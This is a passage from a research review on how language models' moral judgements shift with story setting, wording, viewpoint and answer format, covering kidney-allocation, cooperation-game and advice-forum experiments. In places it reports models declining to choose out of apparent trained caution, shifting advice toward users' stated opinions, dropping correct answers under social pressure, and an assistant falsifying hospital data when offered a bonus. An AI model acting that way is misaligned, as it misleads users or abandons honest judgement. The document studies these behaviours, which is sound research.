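| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Missing out is Patient B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

Knowing the likely outcome is one of the usual grounds for responsibility, so the models' lower ratings for the kidney failure are easy to defend. Their lower ratings for the behaviour are harder to justify, because a person who doesn't know that smoking harms the kidneys still chooses to smoke. People distinguished responsibility for the behaviour from responsibility for the kidney failure better than models did. Models gave nearly the same ratings when someone had wrongly told the patients that the behaviour was safe as when the patients had no access to the information. The ratings differed little between bad advice from a person and bad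 advice from an AI system.

Knowledge also affected who got the kidney. Models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when the patients knew the risk and in 7.5% when they could not easily have known. For non-reasoning models, the share fell from 37.4% to 12.6% according to the main text of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, and from 30.6% to 10.3% according to its appendix, a drop of about two thirds in both cases. People changed their decisions too, though less. In the original survey, about 71% chose Patient A when the patients knew the risk and 62% when they had no easy access to the information. Hosseini and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write in one heading that people do not take access to knowledge into account.

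Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect of thinking by comparing the seven models that ran both with and without it. Thinking raised ratings of the patient's responsibility for the disease by 0.36 points out of 5 and for missing out by 0.56, with no significant effect on responsibility for the behaviour. Random choices rose from 81.5% to 88.0%, mostly because of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of Patient A fell from 32.8% of trials to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose Patient A in at most 5% of trials in either mode, so that share could hardly fall further. For them, thinking could widen the gap only by raising the responsibility ratings.

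### The lung and hip cases

Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other settings, with smoking as Patient B's behaviour. In the lung story, both patients have advanced cancer and an expensive new treatment could extend life by up to ten weeks. In the hip story, both have osteoarthritis. Smoking did not cause it, but matters because it raises the risk of infection and poor wound healing after surgery.

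| | Kidney | Lung | Hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for smoking (1–5) | 4.49 | 4.53 | 4.34 |
| Responsible for the disease (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.63 | 1.75 |
| Responsible for missing out (1–5) | 3.38 | 2.87 | 3.39 |
| Chose Patient A: average of all configurations | 16% | 12% | 23% |
| Chose Patient A: Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking | 0% | 0% | 85% |

The average rate of choosing Patient A varies little between settings, with no statistically significant difference (p = .83). But Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking chose to draw lots in every kidney and lung trial, while it chose Patient A in 85% of hip replacement trials. Testing it only on kidneys and lungs would therefore have led to a wrong prediction for hip replacements.

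This is hard to see in the average because Haiku is only one of 19 configurations, so its increase of 85 percentage points adds about 4.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking went from 33% to 73%, which adds another 2.1. Together they account for 6.6 of the 7.3 points by which the hip average exceeds the kidney average. If another model's rate had fallen by as much as Haiku's rose, the two changes would have cancelled out. The significance test is also poorly suited to finding such a change, because it compares the overall ranking of the rates in each setting, not each model's own rates across settings.

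The smaller difference between the kidney and lung cases is more puzzling. Models held the smoker about equally responsible for both diseases, but half a point less responsible for missing out on treatment in the lung case than in the kidney case. The lung patients have less time left and less to gain from treatment, but neither fact changes what Patient B did. This difference is more likely to be an inconsistency than the large shift in the hip case, where the medical facts are different.

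### Why the hip case may be different

Björk, Lynøe and Juth (2015), in *Are smokers less deserving of expensive treatment?*, distinguish two ways a patient's conduct might affect priority. A *backward-looking* principle gives lower priority to patients who caused their own illness, while a *forward-looking* principle gives lower priority to those whose current behaviour will make the treatment less effective. Both patients in the kidney story have the same prospects, so there is no forward-looking reason to treat them differently. The hip story introduces such a reason by mentioning complications, because a higher risk of complications could be morally relevant and justify a different decision.

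*The effect of smoking on outcomes following primary total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a study of 117,024 patients, finds that smoking adds risk and recommends that smokers stop before surgery. In *There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly*, clinicians similarly argued that patients' conduct could be taken into account because it affects treatment. One said that overweight patients who need a hip replacement have a responsibility to lose weight first because it lowers the risks.

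The hip story comes from *Right to recommend, wrong to require* by Björk, Juth and Lynøe (2018), who asked Swedish physicians and members of the public about a farmer who needed a new hip but refused to stop smoking. Among physicians, 83.9% agreed that surgery should depend on his stopping for four weeks before and after it, as did 86.6% of the public. Both groups most often gave complications as their main reason. Björk and colleagues disagree, arguing that smoking raises the risk only moderately and that surgeons accept other patients, such as older ones, at similar risk.

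That argument is about refusing surgery to a patient when nobody else is waiting for it. When two patients are otherwise identical and only one can have the operation, even a modest difference in risk could be a reasonable basis for choosing between them. Relying on a small advantage may also be more acceptable for hips than for kidneys, because a patient who misses out on a new hip remains in pain, whereas one who misses out on a kidney will probably die.

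However, Patient B has already stopped smoking in the version where the model decides. If both patients also have the same prospects, as they do in the kidney story, the risk of complications cannot justify Haiku's change. Hosseini and colleagues do not print the full hip story for this format, but they do print its questions. One is about a policy of barring patients who don't stop smoking four weeks before surgery. The kidney and lung versions have no such question. Haiku may have taken it as a sign that smoking was a good reason to choose Patient A. If so, the questionnaire caused part of the shift.

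No human data exist for the three-way comparison. The original survey covered only kidneys, and the Swedish studies used different questions about a single patient. In the lung study, some respondents read about a smoker and others about a non-smoker with the same cancer. Among the public, 84% would have offered the non-smoker an expensive new treatment, and 69% would have offered it to the smoker. These figures cannot be compared with the 67.6% who gave Patient A the kidney, because nobody in the lung study had to choose between two patients. It is therefore unknown whether people would also favour Patient A more in the hip case.

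The lung study contains a human parallel to the models' gap. Physicians who held the smoker responsible for her cancer were no less willing to treat her than those who did not. Among members of the public, 64% of those who held her responsible were willing to treat her, against 83% of those who did not. Yet physicians were still less willing to treat the smoker than the non-smoker (61% against 74%), so something about her smoking counted against her.

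### Commitment to equal treatment or trained caution

Hosseini and colleagues interpret the random choices as a stable commitment to giving each patient an equal chance. Another explanation is that training has taught models to avoid answers that could look discriminatory, and that drawing lots is the safest option available. Hosseini and colleagues accept that training plausibly reinforces the preference but argue that it does not explain everything, since models also call the alternative to drawing lots unfair. This argument is weak, because training that discourages a choice could also teach a model to call it unfair.

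A model committed to equal chances should prefer a lottery to not deciding at all, while a cautious one should accept any option that avoids choosing a patient. When Hosseini and colleagues reworded the third option for five models, the models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of trials, "leave it to chance" in 77.8%, "flip a coin" in 73.5% and "decline to choose" in 59.1%. The lower rate for declining suggests that the models gave some weight to equal chances. But the models still declined in most trials, even though declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney, which suggests caution as well.

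The preference for lotteries is also less stable than the main figures suggest. In the main experiment, each model judged many similar stories in one session. When it saw each question alone, choices of a lottery fell from 83% to 64%, still a majority, and choices of Patient A and of Patient B both rose.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined 450 written explanations from five configurations with thinking. In 279 trials, the model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those 279, the explanation acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This shows that the models can connect the two questions. It is weaker evidence of why they chose at random, because almost anyone defending a lottery will mention fairness, and an explanation may not reveal what produced the answer.

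*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, is evidence against a general commitment to equal treatment. It found that models rarely flipped a coin and generally favoured lighter drinkers. Hosseini and colleagues reply that those patients differed in ways that can matter medically, whereas the new stories cancel out the medical effects. This explanation is reasonable, but it limits the commitment to cases where patients differ only in their past conduct. Even in those cases the commitment is incomplete, because models chose Patient A three times as often when the patients had known the risks.

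A general reluctance to act is a less likely explanation. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, gave models two versions of each dilemma, arranged so that doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B recommended doing nothing in both versions of 49% of the dilemmas, while the 70B model did so in 11%. The Gemma and Qwen families showed the same pattern. In the kidney explanations, by contrast, the more advanced models chose at random more often than the lightweight ones (98% versus 72%). The comparison is loose because holding a lottery is an action.

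Models may also have learned a rule specific to medicine. *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), an opinion in chapter 11 of the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, covers organs for transplant and rejects allocation policies based on "patient contribution to illness". The public tends to disagree. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reports that surveys consistently find support for giving lower priority to patients who are at fault, but argues that policy should not follow the surveys. Doctors are divided. In *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility*, fewer than 40% supported considering responsibility in general, but more than half would give lower priority to patients for smoking, heavy drinking or drug abuse. The models' choices are thus closer to the profession's official ethics than to the views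 of many doctors.

Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which the kidney study did not do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows why this comparison matters. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each trained an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Under pressure, such as a bonus for falsifying a hospital's waiting times, Meta's assistant sometimes took actions it had judged wrong, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap between judgement and action.

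The second experiment would use a case outside medicine, in which two firms with equal prospects need the same emergency loan and one caused its own crisis by gambling its reserves. A model with a general commitment to equal chances should draw lots again, while a model following medical ethics could favour the careful firm. Treating patients and firms differently would then need a reason, such as a patient's stronger claim to help when life is at stake.

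## How the setting of a cooperation game changes what models choose

Researchers can also put the model in Peter's place and ask what it will do, rather than ask whether Peter was wrong to break his agreement with Alex. They keep the payoffs of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma fixed, change the story around them, and count how often the model cooperates. If only the payoffs affect the model's choice, the count should be the same in every story.

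### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

People's choices in a cooperation game can depend on its name. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students and Israeli pilots played a multi-round prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". According to Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), players were far less likely to cooperate in the Wall Street version. Those who tried to predict the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

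Changing a game's name may change what players expect of each other, even though the payoffs stay the same. A player who expects others to be ruthless in a "Wall Street Game" may defect to protect themselves, yet have the same view of fairness as someone who cooperates in the "Community Game".

### Friends and chief executives

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran a similar test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which have all long been superseded. They built four games by rearranging the same four payoffs.

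| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Choice that earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 10 for the defector | 3 each | Always defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 each | 3 for the cooperator, 10 for the defector | 2 each | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| Stag hunt | 10 each | 2 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 3 each | The same as the other player's choice |
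| Prisoner's delight | 10 each | 3 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 2 each | Always cooperate |

Researchers combined each of four games with five stories: a diplomatic summit, a meeting between two chief executives, a negotiation over environmental policy between two industry leaders, a talk between colleagues who want promotion, and a chat between friends. The options were always labelled just "C" and "D". Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

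Lorè and Heydari show the cooperation rates only in charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the rates for the chief executives and the friends off those charts, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Game | GPT-3.5: business | GPT-3.5: friends | GPT-4: business | GPT-4: friends | LLaMa-2: business | LLaMa-2: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
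| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 | 32 | 0 | 99 | 3 | 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 | 34 | 0 | 99 | 14 | 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 | 34 | 82 | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 |

Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-3.5 followed the story more than the payoffs, GPT-4 mainly followed the payoffs, and LLaMa-2 responded to both. This seems to contradict the table, where GPT-4 goes from never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to almost always cooperating, while GPT-3.5 never changes by more than 24 points.

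The paper compared the average importance of the games with that of the stories, by measuring how much worse a statistical model predicted the choices without each one. GPT-4 treated four of the stories much alike, which lowered the average for stories, but the friends story mattered about as much as a typical game. GPT-3.5 hardly responded to the payoffs, so even a small response to the story outweighed its response to the game. In the business version of the prisoner's delight, for example, it cooperated only 19% of the time, even though cooperating always earns more.

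Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure consistency directly, with a score that is 1 when a model makes the same choices in both stories. GPT-3.5 scores highest, but they point out that this is because it rarely cooperates in either. They also shrink every effect by 30% as a precaution, though the 30% figure is arbitrary. They report that the friends story raised cooperation by an average of 31 percentage points, but without the shrinking the increase is 44 points.

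The larger problem is that the stories differ in more than the relationship between the players. Lorè and Heydari told the chief executive to seek "the largest profit to your firm", but told the friend to choose what would be best for the friendship and fit their own values. They also told the friend that the other player wanted to preserve the friendship. A point therefore stands for profit in one story and for something like the health of a friendship in the other. The friend's goal is a reason to cooperate that the chief executive lacks, and GPT-4 gave it as a reason when asked to explain its choice in the friends version.

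Simple concern for the friend's points would not explain 99% cooperation. In this prisoner's dilemma, the two friends earn 10 points in total if both cooperate and 12 if only one does. A model trying to maximise their combined points should defect whenever it is more than 75% sure that the friend will cooperate.

The environmental story is the closest of the five to the climate domain. Its players are heads of companies, as in the business story, but GPT-4 cooperated significantly more in the environmental version of the prisoner's dilemma than in the business version. LLaMa-2 also cooperated more in the environmental story than in any other except the friends story. The goal changed here too, because the points measured the company's public image as well as its interests.

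### Six thousand generated stories

Five fixed stories cannot represent whole areas of life, so *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used 6,000 stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, written by Llama 3.3 70B. They covered ten topics, three relationships between the players (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances), and real or imaginary worlds, with 100 stories for each combination. The stories were supposed to describe the consequences of each choice in words, without a table of payoffs. Three models chose between options A and B in each story. The table shows the percentage of stories in which they cooperated, for six of the topics.

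| Topic | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75 | 74 | 70 |
| Business | 54 | 63 | 67 |
| International business | 47 | 58 | 53 |
| US business | 30 | 38 | 43 |
| Social events | 45 | 48 | 66 |
| Sporting events | 26 | 44 | 50 |

All three models cooperate more in the "business" stories than in the "US business" stories, by 24 or 25 points. They also cooperate more in "business" than in "social events", but by only 1 to 15 points. A researcher who had used only the US stories to represent business would therefore have concluded that models cooperate less in business than in social life, the opposite of what the general business stories show.

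The relationship between the players also affected how often the models cooperated. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%, while Llama's rates were 54% and 40%. This difference is easier to justify than a difference between topics, since an ally is more likely to cooperate in return.

Averages hid some of the largest effects. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time overall in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its rate fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. The other two models showed similar drops. Robinson and Burden could predict 70% to 74% of the models' choices from the topic, relationship, type of world and order of the options, so a large part of the variation was systematic. Some of it was unrelated to the story, as swapping the labels A and B changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama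 and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o.

Faulty stories may account for part of the differences between topics. In one printed example, the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires each choose between building an army and investing in the economy. Both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest, so the story is not a prisoner's dilemma. In another, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan conditions, and the strict option is apparently the cooperative one. A model that chooses it may just favour strict lending. If one topic has more stories like these than another, a model could cooperate at different rates in the two topics even if it ignores the setting.

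### Newer models and the words of the game

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on current models. The nearest evidence comes from *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 1,535 stories about risks from AI. Of these, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas, such as one in which rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against itself. Both players cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas with Claude Opus 4.5, 59% with GPT-5.2, 9% with Gemini 3 Pro and 2% with Grok 4.1 Fast.

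The average across all 15 models was 47%. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Having a story at all therefore still makes a large difference to models much newer than GPT-4. They did not compare one area of life with another, but a researcher could do so by sorting their prisoner's dilemmas into domains.

A story's vocabulary can also affect the choice. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma whose options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Describing the game as a neutral task, without its name, made no difference. Renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" cut cooperation to between 36% and 52%. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims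 from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that moralised instructions raised cooperation even though the payoffs stayed the same. A story about friends is more likely than one about rival firms to contain words such as "trust" and "share", which might raise cooperation by themselves.

Some models have the opposite fault and do not adjust to a change that matters. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with a fixed partner, whom a player can reward or punish in later rounds, with games in which partners were shuffled. Human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the models did not respond this way. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, which was consistent but did not reflect the good reason to be more careful with shuffled partners.

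### Choosing, blaming and punishing

A model may defect against a rival chief executive because it expects the rival to defect, because it was instructed to maximise profit, or because it considers defection fair in business. Only the last reason is a judgement about fairness. The same model might still blame a chief executive who defected as much as it would blame a friend who did so. The players in Lorè and Heydari's games also could not communicate, so those who defected broke no agreement, whereas Peter did.

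To connect choice with blame, researchers could have a model play a game in both settings, with the same promise and stated goal, and then judge another player's defection in each. If the model cooperated more with friends but blamed both defectors equally, its choices would more likely reflect its expectations than a double standard about blame.

How a model assigns responsibility may reveal little about how it acts. In the foraging game described earlier, Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's outcome when choosing a location. People who gave it more weight were less inclined to claim more credit for harvests than blame for attacks (a correlation of −0.25). The agents' correlation was weaker, at −0.15, and shrank to a non-significant −0.04 after adjusting for the distance between the partners' choices.

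Punishment is closer to blame, because it responds to what someone else has done. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied punishment with a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer who has 10 points can accept the division or give up as many as 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1.

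The agents punished more often than people did. Their punishment rose sharply between an equal split and one of 16 to 14, then stayed high as the splits became more unequal. People punished more as the unfairness grew and less when they had to give up more points to do it. The agents were less sensitive to how many points they gave up, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more. The agents' more frequent punishment may not reflect a greater commitment to fairness, since a model has no use for the points.

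In a follow-up experiment, asking observers to report their emotions made them more likely to punish. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. A story about a marriage may draw more attention to feelings than one about a contract, and so could lead to harsher punishment. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their only setting was an anonymous game about points, so their experiment, like the foraging one, cannot show whether a model treats a selfish business partner and a selfish friend alike.

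## Separating domain effects from wording, viewpoint and answer format

Researchers cannot tell how much of a gap between two domains comes from the setting until they know how much verdicts vary within one domain. Suppose a researcher turns 100 business stories into stories about couples, and a model changes its verdict in 24 of them. The model might also change 24 verdicts if the stories stayed in business and only the narrator or the order of the questions changed, so the change of domain may not explain the first result.

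### Retelling the same quarrel

The most detailed measurements come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had another model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a minor sentence or adding one about the weather. Two dealt with viewpoint. One of these kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other told the story in the third person about "the main person". The other six rewrites added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

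Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models, all since superseded, judge whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or ask for more information. They compared each new verdict with the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. They also tried different ways of asking for the verdict on a smaller sample.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed, on average | Range across the four models |
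|---|---|---|
| Surface details | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Viewpoint | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or fixed answers | 55.0% | 47–69% |

When the models judged the same post three times, their verdicts differed on 8.3% of posts on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than this run-to-run noise, but their comparison overstates the noise. Three runs give three chances for an odd verdict, whereas the models judged each edited post only once. If a model's verdicts on a post vary between two options, a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only one third to two thirds as often as three runs will differ among themselves. Measured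 the same way as the edits, the noise is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably do change a few verdicts.

The effect of viewpoint is much larger than the noise, but the wording of the prompts changed along with the viewpoint. The original prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's labels as answers. The prompts for the first-person rewrites used "in the wrong" or "at fault" instead. The prompt for the third-person rewrites kept "asshole" in the question, but its answer labels were about who was "at fault". These wording changes could matter, since someone can be at fault for a missed appointment without being an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also accept that a new viewpoint can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems.

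Viewpoint matters when comparing domains because it often changes with the domain. People usually describe their own relationships in the first person, while stories about companies and governments are more often in the third person. A researcher who collects natural examples from each domain will therefore collect different viewpoints too.

Models' judgements were least stable on ambiguous posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two different overall rates of change for posts where a model had originally blamed nobody, 30.2% and 54.0%, both far above the 12.4% average for all posts and rewrites. The rate was 8.9% where the model had blamed the other person. A domain with more ambiguous stories will therefore seem less stable even if the model treats it no differently, so researchers need to measure baseline variation separately in each domain.

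Persuasive remarks could also have the opposite of their intended effect. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended by asking whether he was wrong, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. With or without thinking, every model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. However, the paper notes that ten pairs leave an uncertainty of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

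### Asking for the verdict in another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested answer formats on 1,200 original and rewritten posts. In three structured formats, the model chose its verdict from fixed labels. In one, it gave the verdict before its explanation; in another, it gave the explanation first; and in the third, it received the instructions in a system message, which sets the rules for a conversation. On average, two of these formats produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time.

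Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which was 0.55 here, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sets of verdicts achieve:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 28%, since (0.676 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) = 0.55.

According to the abstract, only 35.7% of the combinations of model and post received the same verdict in "all three" formats. This figure apparently includes the free-form prompt in the last row of the table, which contained only the post. An appendix shows that the three structured formats agreed with one another in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

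With the free-form prompt, which is closest to how people use chatbots, models often gave advice without blaming anyone, and the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change may come from misclassification, because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts. In a validation sample, that model agreed with two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, though it agreed with them much more often on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

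Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that answer format matters more than any change to the story, but their samples do not allow such a direct comparison. For the format test, they chose equal numbers of posts with each of four verdicts. The most stable verdict, that the other person was at fault, therefore made up a quarter of that sample, compared with 55.6% of the full collection. Because the format test had a larger share of posts with less stable verdicts, its rates of change would probably have been lower on the full collection.

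A model that is stable in one respect can be unstable in another. GPT-4.1 repeated its own verdicts most reliably, but it changed 39% of them when the instructions moved to the system message, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's verdicts matched across all three structured formats about as often with thinking (69.2% of cases) as without it (67.8%).

The timing of a test could also matter, because a company may update a model between runs. A researcher who tests business stories in March and relationship stories in April could mistake such an update for a difference between the domains. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tries to separate the effect of the word "yes" from that of its position and the verdict it stands for, took the useful precaution of repeating identical prompts three days to four weeks apart.

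### Relevant details and irrelevant ones

Some details ought to affect a verdict, so a change of verdict is not always a fault. When Sauter and Schirmer added family ties, vivid suffering or explicit benefits to their dilemmas, models that usually kept to moral rules shifted towards breaking them about as much as models that often broke them. A model's strictness in ordinary cases is therefore a poor predictor of how much its verdicts will shift when the setting changes.

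Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so it is unclear how much of the shift any extra sentence would have caused. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the shifts went in the same direction.

Averages can hide differences between models and people. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5, like people, responded more to family ties and suffering than to explicit benefits. But across individual dilemmas, the effect of family ties on Claude had almost no correlation with the effect on people (0.09). The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, too few to measure such a correlation well.

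Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) included both relevant and irrelevant changes in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, a study led by Google DeepMind. They used 200 dilemmas to simulate 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each conversation, a user described a dilemma, gave one argument for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

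As with a sensible adviser, remarks about the weather had no effect on the models' advice, while relevant new facts moved it by as much as 0.66 points on average. But swapping the order of the two arguments reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting them between two messages did so in 10% to 24%. When the arguments came in separate messages, the later one had more influence, but when they came in a single message, their order had no significant effect on the average rating.

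The user's own opinion had a smaller effect. If the user said at the start what they thought they should do, GPT and both Gemini models shifted their advice towards that opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. This form of flattery could be mistaken for a domain effect if people state their opinions more openly when describing a marriage than when describing a merger.

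Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once because of cost. They used a temperature of zero, but a model's answers can still vary at that setting, so some of the reversals may be noise. Some of the ratings may be noise too, as they exactly matched human ratings in 86% of a test sample. The consistent preference for the later argument is harder to explain as noise, which would not favour one position.

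A comparison of domains should present the facts of every scenario in the same order and in the same number of messages. A user might paste a business dispute into one long message but describe a quarrel with a partner bit by bit, ending with the partner's worst behaviour.

### Other people's opinions

Stories also differ in whose opinions they mention. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, the models changed a wrong answer after a helpful remark 40.2% of the time and a right answer after a misleading one 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions, models follow social pressure whether or not it improves their answer.

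That conclusion is doubtful, because the models' first answers to the moral questions were correct only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, it cannot tell a helpful remark from a misleading one, so equal rates are to be expected. The experiment is better evidence of how easily remarks change models' answers. After misleading remarks, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2%.

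A story about a couple is likely to include their friends' opinions, and one about a contract may include a lawyer's advice. Such opinions resemble the remarks in this experiment, so matched stories should include similar opinions from similar sources, or none.

### Gender, closeness and anger

Rewriting a business story as a romance can easily change the characters' genders by accident. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested how gender affects blame with 11,270 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". They rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other person. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, judged whether the narrator was at fault.

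Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds that the narrator was blamed by between 9% and 52%. The other person's gender had a larger effect. Making that person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

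The effect was smaller in practice than the odds suggest, because the models rarely blamed narrators. Changing gender altered between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts, and the net shift in favour of women was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

Some of the verdict changes linked to gender were probably noise. GPT-5 mini changed 10.7% of its verdicts when the gender changed, but when it judged the same version of a post five times, 7% to 10% of its verdicts differed from the majority. Two single runs could therefore easily disagree on a tenth of posts by chance. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a gender effect, because random changes would favour and disfavour women about equally often. Of GPT-5 mini's changes, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 disfavoured them.

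The effect of the other person's gender also varied with the type of conflict. It was 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points stronger in relationship conflicts than in posts without that theme, and 2.0 to 4.5 points weaker in family conflicts. This resembles a change between domains in the weight given to gender. But changing one partner's gender also changes whether a couple is same-sex, which complicates that interpretation. The overall gender effect persisted when Sharma and colleagues excluded romantic relationships, but they did not compare types of conflict in that check.

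In Yeo and Jaidka's stories, the person who may betray the main character is a woman, Brenda, only in the relationship version. Sharma and colleagues found that models rated women in the other person's position about a third to half a point less responsible than men, on a ten-point scale. A model with this tendency would be more lenient towards Brenda than towards her male counterpart, Peter, which could hide a harsher standard for couples than for firms.

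Closeness between the people involved also affects answers, and its effect may depend on whose view the model gives. *Mind the Gap* tested this with 1,296 versions of the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone must choose between reporting a wrongdoer and staying loyal. Like people, models favoured reporting less often when the wrongdoer was a friend or relative rather than a stranger. They also chose reporting more often when asked "Would you report it?" than when asked what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) similarly found inconsistencies between what models considered right, what they expected people to do and what they would do themselves.

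A model may therefore predict that people will protect a relative but judge that they should not. Yeo and Jaidka asked for a prediction, while Yu and colleagues asked for the model's own view. That difference alone could make a relationship result from the first study differ from a business result from the second.

Stories about betrayal by a partner may contain more anger than stories about a broken contract. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested how anger affects judgements of blame in legal cases, such as one about a salesman who conceals a defect in a used car. They induced anger by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's hidden states. When they changed the hidden states of models with thinking on, anger tended to increase blame and recommended punishment, as it does in people. With thinking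 off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models.

Tak and colleagues' results suggest that a gap between an emotional domain and a calmer one could depend on whether thinking is on, so researchers should compare the domains with thinking on and off. The study used open models, most of them small. It induced anger in the model itself, so it does not show that an angry user or character would have the same effect.

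### When to believe a gap between domains

To compare a domain gap with baseline variation, a researcher could write 200 matched pairs of stories, each with a business and a relationship version, and ask a model whether the person who broke their word deserves serious blame. The researcher would also run the business stories a second time and run a reworded version of each.

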